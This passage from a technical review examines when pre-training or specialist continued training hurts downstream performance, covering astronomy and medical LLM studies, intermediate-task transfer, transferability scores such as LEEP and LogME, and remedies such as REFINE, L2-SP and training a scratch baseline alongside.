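The best-known failure is in astronomy. *AstroLLaMA-Chat* (2024) reported "notable improvements" after training Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of astronomy papers, but its quantitative benchmarking was still in progress. In *AstroMLab 2*, Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later tested the model on 4,425 multiple-choice questions that a Google model had written from 885 review articles. They also trained larger models on the same training text.

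The base-model columns in the table show how often the model, before any fine-tuning for conversation, gave the highest probability to the right letter. The chat columns show how often a conversational version wrote out the right answer. All scores are percentages.

| Starting model | Base, no astronomy text | Base, with it | Change | Chat, no astronomy text | Chat, with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
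| LLaMA-2-7B | 51.3 | 44.3 | −7.0 | 50.3 | 41.4 | −8.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.0 | 71.9 | −0.1 | 72.9 | 61.8 | −11.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, summaries of whole papers | 72.0 | 72.3 | +0.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | −3.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 73.9 | 76.0 | +2.1 | 70.7 | 64.7 | −6.0 |

With this many questions, the sampling error of each score is about 0.7 points, so the 7B model's loss is real, the 70B model's gain probably is, and the 8B base models didn't change. Differences in room to improve would produce the opposite pattern, because the 7B model had by far the most.

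However, the comparison between 7B and 70B isn't fully controlled. The 7B models came from an earlier project, and the first of them was trained only through a LoRA correction to its weights, so the training recipes may differ as well as the model sizes.

Data quality also matters. Training on summaries of whole papers did not improve the 8B base model, but it cut the chat version's drop in score from 11.1 points to 3.9. Pan and colleagues also report that adding carefully chosen material beyond research papers can raise the score even at 8B. A follow-up, *AstroMLab 3* (2024), trained an 8B model on such a wider collection, including Wikipedia articles, and claims astronomy performance at the level of GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI. *AstroMLab 4* (2025) reports 89.0% on the same benchmark for a 70B model, but it started from the newer Llama 3.1, so that score isn't comparable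 with the 76.0% above. A small model's drop in score after training on one collection of text is therefore weak evidence that small models can't benefit from specialist text.

The chat columns are also hard to compare because the models had different instruction training. Meta's chat models had Meta's own, while Pan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 30,000 conversations, only a third of them about astronomy. The difference between the columns therefore reflects both the astronomy text and the weaker instruction training. When Pan and colleagues scored their 70B chat model by the probability it gave each answer letter, it reached 75.4%, against 71.4% for Meta's, so it still had the knowledge but was worse at producing a full answer.

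Continued pre-training can also directly damage instruction-following in a model that has already learned to hold conversations, because raw text doesn't look like conversation. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) describes a way to isolate this effect by comparing two versions of the training. The first trains the LoRA correction on the conversational model. The second trains it on the base model and then adds it to the conversational model, which works if the two models have very similar weights.

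### Does size decide who benefits?

Newer studies don't support a simple rule that large models gain and small ones lose. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) found that specialised models beat general ones in their own field, and that their advantage grew with model size. It had started from the opposite hypothesis, that large models would benefit less from specialisation because they can hold general and specialist knowledge at once.

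For *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They blended each trained model's weights with the original's to preserve its ability to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, the 7B model gained most in one Qwen generation and the 0.6B model gained most in the other, while a 0.5B model ended slightly below its starting score.

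On HealthBench, which scores health conversations against criteria written by physicians, only the same 7B and 0.6B models improved on their starting scores, while the newer generation's 1.7B, 4B and 8B models got worse. The test used 180 prompts, mostly machine-translated, so small changes could be noise. Even so, the results show no steady trend with model size.

Doll and colleagues also had another language model judge the answers. These preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for the multiple-choice scores. Most of the early gain was in style. With only six models to compare, the difference in timing has a p-value of 0.06. A short stage of specialist training can therefore raise preference scores before the model knows much more medicine. The researchers found no catastrophic forgetting on general benchmarks, perhaps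 because of the blending.

Larger models don't always forget less. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting during continued fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights.

In another case, which Portuguese text worked better depended on the model's size. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued the pre-training of a 7B and a 1.1B model in Portuguese. They trained one version of each model on 100 billion tokens of web text and another on two passes through the 10 billion most educational tokens. On a Portuguese benchmark, the 7B model rose from 29.5 to 34.6 with the full text and to 37.6 with the educational text. The 1.1B model rose from 10.2 to 14.4 with the full text and to 13.7 with the educational text.

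All four versions improved, so none shows negative transfer. Selecting educational text raised the larger model's score by 3.0 points and lowered the smaller one's by 0.7. But when both versions train on 20 billion tokens, the educational text gives better results at both sizes. Almeida and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to use selected text fully, but a simpler explanation is that the 1.1B model benefited from five times as much training.

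### An extra task before the target

In an early study, *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) trained three pre-trained models on an intermediate labelled task before the target task. The models were ELMo, a recurrent network, and GPT and BERT, which are transformers. The target was GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Three of the four intermediate tasks involved judging how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The fourth involved judging whether a sentence was real or had a few pairs of words swapped. The table gives the average validation score and, in brackets, the change from using no intermediate task.

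| Intermediate task | BERT | GPT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 80.9 (+0.1) | 76.0 (+0.6) | 64.8 (+1.0) |
| Inference, varied text (MNLI) | 82.4 (+1.6) | 76.7 (+1.3) | 66.4 (+2.6) |
| Inference, image captions (SNLI) | 81.4 (+0.6) | 76.0 (+0.6) | 66.4 (+2.6) |
| Real or fake sentence | 77.4 (−3.4) | 76.6 (+1.2) | 66.9 (+3.1) |

On the separate test data, with the best intermediate task for each target, BERT gained 1.4 points, GPT 2.8 and ELMo 3.7. BERT, the strongest model, gained least, as expected if stronger models have less room to improve. As a share of the remaining error, however, the gains were 7%, 11% and 10%, so the order of GPT and ELMo depends on the scale.

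Training on the fake-sentence task lowered BERT's score on all eight GLUE tasks where the score could change, and raised ELMo's on all eight. BERT's smaller headroom can't explain its losses, and its gains from the MNLI task showed that it could still improve. Unfamiliar text can't explain the losses either, because the sentences came from a collection of books BERT had already trained on. ELMo may have learned something about word order that BERT had already learned, but that would explain only why BERT didn't improve, not why it got worse.

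Part of the harm may come from unstable training. Phang and colleagues used the largest version of BERT and noted that fine-tuning it could fail on small datasets. With at most 1,000 examples per target task, the fake-sentence stage lowered BERT's score by 10.3 points on average, and its MNLI accuracy fell to 35.3%, about the same as guessing among three answers. But with the full data, the stage still lowered BERT's score on every task, including those where Phang and colleagues kept the best of 20 runs. The three models also differ in their pre-training text and objectives, so the reversal can't be attributed to architecture alone.

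### A scratch baseline for language models

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) could run the usual test in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* because a program generated as many training examples as they needed. Each example lists facts and rules and asks for the next step of a proof, which the model must give without writing out any reasoning. An example's difficulty is measured by its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right next step from a dead end.

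The training curriculum raised the maximum lookahead each time the model reached 98% accuracy. With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% on problems with lookahead up to 256, but it stalled at about 45% when trained on the full range from the start.

They then trained two models from both pre-trained and random weights, tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for each. With the same computing budget, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 63 from pre-trained weights and 23 from random weights, while Qwen3-0.6B reached 35 from random weights. Starting from pre-trained weights, Pythia reached 23 with about 53 times less computation, and Qwen reached 35 with about 117 times less.

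Qwen was better from scratch, so it had less headroom, but it still gained more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the curriculum builds on abilities already in the pre-trained weights, and Qwen had much more pre-training. The two models also differ in design and training text, and Qwen's saving was measured at a harder level, where progress may take more training.

Comparing checkpoints of a single model gives better control. Pythia checkpoints with more pre-training needed less computation to make progress on a new skill, which is the opposite of overtraining. Both findings can hold because overtraining comes largely from fine-tuning damaging what a model already knows, and the Pythia test measures only the new skill.

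Pre-training also seems to raise the maximum lookahead. Huang and colleagues estimate, from curves fitted to the training runs, that Qwen could eventually reach a lookahead of about 324 from pre-trained weights and 120 from random ones. Both limits are extrapolations, but the pre-trained model did reach 256 in a run with larger curriculum steps.

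## Can a loss be predicted or prevented?

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of pre-training by training each model from both pre-trained and random weights. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the effect, and for training methods that prevent a loss in performance.

### Scores for choosing a pre-trained model

A transferability score is a low-compute estimate of how well a pre-trained model will do on a downstream task. To calculate one, researchers usually run the labelled downstream examples through the frozen network once and measure how well its outputs match the labels.

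One of the best known is LEEP, the log expected empirical prediction, which Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, designed for networks pre-trained as classifiers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run each of the n downstream examples x through the network and record θ(x, z), the probability it assigns to each source class z. The source classes needn't make sense for the downstream task.
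2. Estimate how often each downstream label y goes with each source class. P(y, z) is the sum of θ(x, z) over the examples with label y, divided by n. Dividing it by P(z), the average of θ(x, z) over all examples, gives P(y | z).
3. Use these to predict each example's label, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · θ(xᵢ, z) )

Suppose a network has learned to tell animals from vehicles, and the downstream task is to tell forests from streets.

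| Photograph | Label | θ (animal) | θ (vehicle) | Probability given to the right label | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| 2 | Forest | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| 3 | Street | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| 4 | Street | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.39 |

The animal probabilities add up to 2.0, and the forest photographs contribute 1.6 of that, so P(forest | animal) is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. P(forest | vehicle) is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. The first photograph's probability of being a forest is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The LEEP score is the average of the last column, −0.39. A perfect score is 0, and a network that always gave animal and vehicle a probability of 0.5 each would score log 0.5, or −0.69.

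*PACTran* (2022) points out that LEEP uses the same examples to estimate P(y | z) and to calculate the score, so it behaves more like a training error than an error on new data. In the extreme case where the network assigns each of the four photographs to a different source class with certainty, each source class would be paired with only one label, and LEEP would be 0, its best possible score, even if the labels were random.

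You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, avoid this by asking how probable the labels are when averaged over all possible linear output layers, instead of using only the best one:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(w) p(y | F, w) dw

F is the table of frozen features, y the list of labels, and w the weights of the output layer. Features that fit the labels only with one finely adjusted set of weights get a low score, because most of the other weights in the average fit badly. If the weights and the noise are assumed to follow normal distributions, the integral has an exact solution, and LogME is the logarithm of that solution divided by the number of examples. LogME doesn't need source classes, so it also works for self-supervised models. Kaichao You and colleagues tested it on 22 models and 17 tasks and found it up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning every candidate.

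### Rankings that leave out the scratch baseline

Most of these scores only rank pre-trained models against each other. A model with a LEEP score of −0.39 looks better than one with −0.50, but neither score is enough to tell whether the better model will beat a network trained from scratch. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) criticize the scores for assuming that adding a source always helps. On three sets of abdominal CT scans, networks that other researchers had trained only on the downstream data beat every model that Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned, although the margins were tiny and the set-ups differed.

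Even a perfect ranking of fine-tuned models can fail to show that pre-training hurt one of them. In the muscle-recording benchmark, MOMENT-B ranks fourth of nine after fine-tuning and TimesFM ranks seventh, although pre-training hurt MOMENT-B and helped TimesFM. Someone who had to use one of these architectures could not tell from the ranking whether pre-training would hurt it.

*A Multi-Stage Attentive Transfer Learning Framework for Improving COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2021) adds a baseline by calculating LEEP for the same network with and without pre-training and taking the difference. Both networks are frozen, so the difference estimates the gain over a copy with random weights, not over a network trained from scratch. Scores from frozen networks were already poor predictors of the best fine-tuned model on individual muscle datasets.

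*Quantifying Dataset Similarity to Guide Transfer Learning* (2025) proposes a cross-learning score that measures how well a model trained on the source data predicts the downstream data, and vice versa. It uses the score to sort sources into positive, ambiguous and negative transfer zones. In theory, the score is linked to the angle between the two tasks' decision boundaries, which is similar to the angle that determines whether transfer helps or hurts in linear regression.

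For time series, the problem is still mainly one of choosing among pre-trained models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Transferability Metrics for Time Series Foundation Models*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, combine three scores in a method called TEMPLATE:

- The dependency learning score compares the main pattern in a network's features for the full signal with the main pattern in its features for the slow trend alone.
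- The pattern learning score measures how much of the trend features a leading pattern accounts for.
- The task adaptation score uses centred kernel alignment to estimate how well the features suit the downstream task.

TEMPLATE's rankings are scored by weighted Kendall's τ. The unweighted version counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. The weighted version gives the best models more influence. TEMPLATE ranked pre-trained models better than an earlier method, ETran, with a τ 35% higher across five kinds of downstream task. But τ only measures how well a method orders the models relative to each other, so it could be 1 even if every pre-trained model did worse than its scratch baseline.

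Other methods learn from past results. *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about 0.6 between its estimates and actual fine-tuned performance on unseen datasets. In *SwiftTS*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) train a network on records of how eight pre-trained models performed on different datasets. They argue that features measured before fine-tuning predict the result poorly when the downstream data are unfamiliar, because the weights then change a lot. Their candidates are all pre-trained models, but the approach could easily include the missing baseline if someone added records of networks trained from scratch.

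### How stable the rankings are

Papers often disagree about which score works best. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) built 715,000 experiments by varying the pool of source models, the downstream dataset and the measure of success. A small change to any of these could reverse the ranking of two scores. Averaged over many experiments, LogME was best for choosing source datasets in image segmentation, a variant of LEEP was best for choosing architectures in image classification, and GBC was best for finding which downstream task would benefit most from a given model.

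Claßen and colleagues tested the stability of seven transferability scores on eight medical image datasets. They calculated the scores on five random subsets of each dataset at several sizes, keeping the same mix of classes. With 5% of the training data from a breast ultrasound dataset, about 27 images, LogME ranked a network pre-trained on blood cells as the best source for four subsets and the worst for the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last every time. More data made the rankings steadier, but even with all the training images, they agreed poorly with how well the networks performed after fine-tuning.

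The order after fine-tuning wasn't reliable either. The same blood-cell network came third, sixth or tenth on the breast task, depending on the training data. Some differences were also too small to matter. On the breast task, the best source reached 88.5% and four others tied for second at 85.9%, a gap of four images in a test set of 156. Because the order is partly chance, the scores are unlikely to predict it well. These experiments all used ResNet-18, so they don't show how well the scores would handle a sign reversal between architectures.

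### Deciding whether to pre-train a graph network

*When to Pre-Train Graph Neural Networks?* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents W2PGNN, a method meant to judge whether pre-training is likely to help before any is done. It estimates whether the downstream graphs look like graphs that the pre-training data could have produced.

It relies on graphons. A graphon is a function B(u, v) that gives the probability of an edge between two nodes at positions u and v, each between 0 and 1. To generate a graph, one draws a random position for each node and then connects each pair with the probability that B gives. W2PGNN sorts the pre-training graphs into groups, fits a graphon to each group, and looks for the mixture of these that comes closest to the graphon of the downstream data:

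feasibility = − min dist(α₁B₁ + … + αₖBₖ, B(downstream))

The weights α are not negative and add up to 1. Suppose each graphon were a single edge probability, and the pre-training groups had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. An equal mixture would exactly match a downstream graph with edge probability 0.3, so the feasibility would be 0, the highest possible value. If the downstream probability were 0.7, the closest mixture would be 0.2 away and the feasibility would be −0.2. The real method uses a distance designed for comparing graphs, and groups the data in three ways (by field, by shape and all together).

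Cao and colleagues compared the feasibility of different combinations of pre-training datasets with the downstream score each produced. The score was the best result among four pre-training models for node tasks and among seven for molecule tasks, all with frozen weights. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.81 across nine downstream datasets. Simpler measures, such as how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, sometimes gave negative correlations.

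Choosing pre-training data without testing every combination can save many runs. Trying all ten pairs from five collections of molecules with seven pre-training methods would take 70 pre-training runs. W2PGNN also helped to choose pre-training data, though not consistently. Pre-training on the two datasets it chose, rather than on all six, improved results on two node tasks by 2.2 and 2.0 points but worsened them on two others by 0.7 and 1.3. *Better with Less*, by Xu, Huang and colleagues, also found that more graph data doesn't necessarily improve downstream results.

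Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether pre-training beats training from scratch. It uses the best pre-trained model as its benchmark, and no feasibility value marks the point where pre-training starts to hurt. The method also uses only the graphs' structure, not the labels or the neural network. It would therefore give GIN and GAT the same feasibility on the chemistry datasets, where the same pre-training helped one and hurt the other.

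### A new encoder beside the frozen one

Since prediction is unreliable, it may be better to train in a way that limits the damage from bad pre-training. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu, Nakada and colleagues, 2025) proposes REFINE, which keeps the pre-trained network f frozen and trains a new encoder h on the downstream inputs. A linear classifier then uses both sets of features, f(x) and h(x). The new encoder only has to learn what the pre-trained features miss, and it can learn the whole task if they are useless. It can also be small. In one set-up, REFINE trained 4.88% as many weights as the frozen network had.

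The method comes with a guarantee. Over a certain class of downstream tasks, REFINE's worst expected error is no larger than the worst error of a network trained from scratch or of a probe on the frozen features, whichever is smaller, except for constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that:

- the task is regression with squared error and Gaussian noise, and the inputs lie in a bounded region;
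- the true function and the frozen features are smooth, and a probe on those features can approximate the function to within a fixed error;
- training finds the weights with the lowest possible training error, and the networks compared have similar capacity.

The guarantee is about how fast the error falls as data accumulate, so it doesn't promise that REFINE will win on a particular dataset. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is:

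n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + p/n

Here n is the number of downstream examples, d is the number of inputs, β measures how smooth the function is, and p is the number of frozen features. The first term is the usual rate for training from scratch, and the second is the error added by fitting weights to the frozen features. With β = 1.5 and d = 3, the first term is n^(−1/2). With 256 frozen features, the second term is larger when there are fewer than 65,536 (256²) examples. Useless features can therefore increase the error on small datasets even though the guarantee holds.

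Xu and colleagues tested REFINE on image classification after randomly changing 40% or 80% of the pre-training labels. They also pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and transferred to CIFAR-10. An adapter here is a small trainable network on top of the frozen features, and distillation trains a new network partly to imitate the pre-trained one. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 40% of source labels flipped | 80% of source labels flipped | Pre-trained on CIFAR-100 |
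|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 56.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Probe | 65.5 | 19.5 | 38.9 |
| Adapter | 65.8 | 18.5 | 38.2 |
| LoRA | 65.5 | 22.9 | 43.1 |
| Distillation | 57.0 | 53.5 | not run |
| REFINE | 66.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 |

With 80% of the labels flipped, the probe, adapter and LoRA lost more than 30 points, while REFINE matched the network without transfer. With 40% flipped, REFINE kept the benefit of the pre-trained features. But after pre-training on CIFAR-100, it was 2.2 points below the network without transfer, with a spread of about 0.4 between runs, so it greatly reduced negative transfer but did not prevent it. In the other six transfers between naturally different datasets, REFINE had a higher average than the network without transfer, although in one of them the lead was only 0.3 points.

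The comparison leaves out ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, which most people would try first. All the methods also used the same learning rate, so tuning it for each method might change the gaps.

REFINE can also add information the pre-trained network never had. Xu and colleagues used scGPT, a model pre-trained on gene activity in single cells, to identify regions of a lymph node. With 1,000 labelled cells, a probe and an adapter reached F1 scores of only 0.24 to 0.29. A graph network trained from scratch with the cells' positions reached about 0.47, and REFINE reached about 0.52 by adding an encoder for the positions. The loss came largely from missing inputs, so it is weak evidence about whether pre-training damaged the weights.

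Meftah and colleagues take a similar approach to language, but their method, PretRand, keeps training the pre-trained units, together with randomly initialised units added beside them. It brings the outputs of the two branches to a similar scale so that neither dominates, and learns how much to rely on each branch for each class.

PretRand, which adds randomly initialised units to a pre-trained model, was designed after a study of individual neurons. One neuron responded to names such as "George" and "Washington" before fine-tuning, but began to respond to any capitalised word, such as "Man" or "Father", during fine-tuning on tweets. Random units start without such learned responses. PretRand improved on ordinary fine-tuning in four word-labelling tasks, but it has no guarantee like REFINE's.

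### Holding the weights back

Another family of remedies changes the fine-tuning itself. L2-SP (the SP stands for starting point) adds a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights v:

downstream error + λ · |w − v|²

In the linear regression example with uncorrelated inputs, if the downstream error is the sum of squared errors, L2-SP gives exactly the blend of source and scratch weights described earlier, with a source share of λ/(n + λ). The best λ is s²d/b, which is 2,000 for the model with 200 weights and 500 for the one with 50, and it gives the best blend's error, ab/(a + b). The penalty needs separate tuning for each architecture, since the large model's best blend gave the small model no benefit.

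In a deep network, setting λ to zero doesn't recover the scratch baseline, because training still starts from the pre-trained weights. L2-SP can protect useful features from being overwritten, and such overwriting may be GAT's problem in link prediction. If the starting weights are the problem, as they seemed to be for the physics networks, staying close to them could make performance worse.

Batch spectral shrinkage (BSS) works on features instead of weights. It takes the table of features for a batch of examples and splits it into independent directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the features vary along it. BSS then penalises the k smallest singular values:

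downstream error + η · (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)

BSS penalizes weak directions on the theory that they are the least likely to transfer and that fine-tuning on few examples can fit noise through them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' work on TEMPLATE offers some support, since larger singular values changed less during fine-tuning than smaller ones. However, they used that finding to design scores, not to test BSS. Weak directions can also matter. In brain recordings, the response to an event is tiny compared with the rest of the signal, so a penalty on small variations might suppress it.

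You et al. argue that refinements of this kind usually improve results without changing which pre-trained model is best. If so, someone can choose a model first and add the penalty later. That ranking doesn't settle whether the chosen model beats a baseline trained from scratch, because a penalty that helps every pre-trained model could turn a small loss into a gain.

A badly designed penalty can itself cause harm. *Fine-tuning Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Graph Generative Patterns* (2023) proposes training a network to reconstruct the downstream data's graphon while it learns the task. A simplified version that reconstructed the graphon directly improved little on ordinary fine-tuning and sometimes led to negative transfer.

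Training the output layer before the rest of the model takes less work, since there is no penalty to tune. Fine-tuning then starts from the performance a probe on frozen features can reach, so the method works best when the pre-trained features are already good. They weren't in the muscle benchmark, where none of the nine frozen models beat its scratch baseline on average.

Fine-tuning from an earlier pre-training checkpoint can help when pre-training has gone on too long, as it did for OLMo-1B and for the image networks of Gutstein and colleagues. This requires developers to have saved and published their checkpoints, and each checkpoint tried needs its own fine-tuning run. The checkpoint at step zero has random weights, so including it in the search also tests training from scratch.

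### Training both and keeping the better one

The simplest remedy is to train the network twice, once from pre-trained weights and once from random weights, and keep the version that does better on validation data (labelled examples held out of training). This doesn't require knowing why pre-training hurts.

| Remedy | Extra work | How it can still lose to the scratch baseline |
|---|---|---|
| REFINE | Train a small new encoder | Useless frozen features add error on small datasets |
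| Random units (PretRand) | Train a second branch | The pre-trained branch can still mislead the network |
| L2-SP | Tune the penalty | It keeps the weights near a bad starting point |
| BSS | Tune the penalty and k | It may suppress weak but useful signals |
| Output layer first | A short extra training stage | The frozen features may be poor |
| Earlier checkpoint | Fine-tune each checkpoint | Every saved checkpoint may be worse than random weights |
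| Train both | Train and tune a scratch baseline | The validation data may favour the wrong network |

Comparing two starting points takes extra compute mainly because it requires a second training run, which often has to be longer than fine-tuning. In the object detection experiments of He and colleagues, it took three times as many steps as a typical fine-tuning run. Tuning multiplies the number of runs, so testing nine combinations of settings for each starting point takes 18. This is practical for small networks, and it adds little work when someone is already fine-tuning a dozen candidates. For a large language model, engineers can make this comparison only for an extra stage of pre-training.

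The risk of choosing wrongly depends on how often the two networks differ. Let c be the share of examples that only the better network gets right and s the share that only the worse one gets right, so the true difference in accuracy is g = c − s. With m independent validation examples, the chance of picking the worse network is approximately:

Φ( −g√m / √(c + s − g²) )

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The table applies this formula to the case where, on 20% of the examples, exactly one of the two networks is right.

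| True difference | 100 validation examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% | 24% | 1% |
| 3 points | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 100 examples, the choice between two networks that differ by 1 point is close to random. The average loss from choosing wrongly, which is the size of the mistake times its probability, is 0.4 points when the networks differ by 1 point, 0.8 when they differ by 3 and 0.1 when they differ by 10. A small validation set is therefore enough to detect large losses, such as the 6.5 points that GAT lost in chemistry, but not small ones.

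Real validation sets can be even smaller. The breast ultrasound dataset has 78 validation images, which by the same calculation gives a 28% chance of missing a 3-point difference. Holding out more images would leave fewer for training. Cross-validation avoids much of this problem by rotating the held-out part, but comparing the two starting points with five rotations takes ten training runs.

Comparing several checkpoints, penalties and architectures on the same 100 examples tends to inflate the selected model's validation score, so measuring its true performance requires a separate test set.

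Choosing between two finished networks also can't outperform the better one, whereas a well-tuned blend in linear regression beats both. A sensible compromise is to add one of the other remedies as a third candidate and choose among the three using validation data.

None of this works if the validation data differ from the conditions in which the network will be used. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, validation in the training house would have favoured, by one point, a PPO agent trained from scratch over one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, but the DINOv2 agent did far better once the house's appearance changed.
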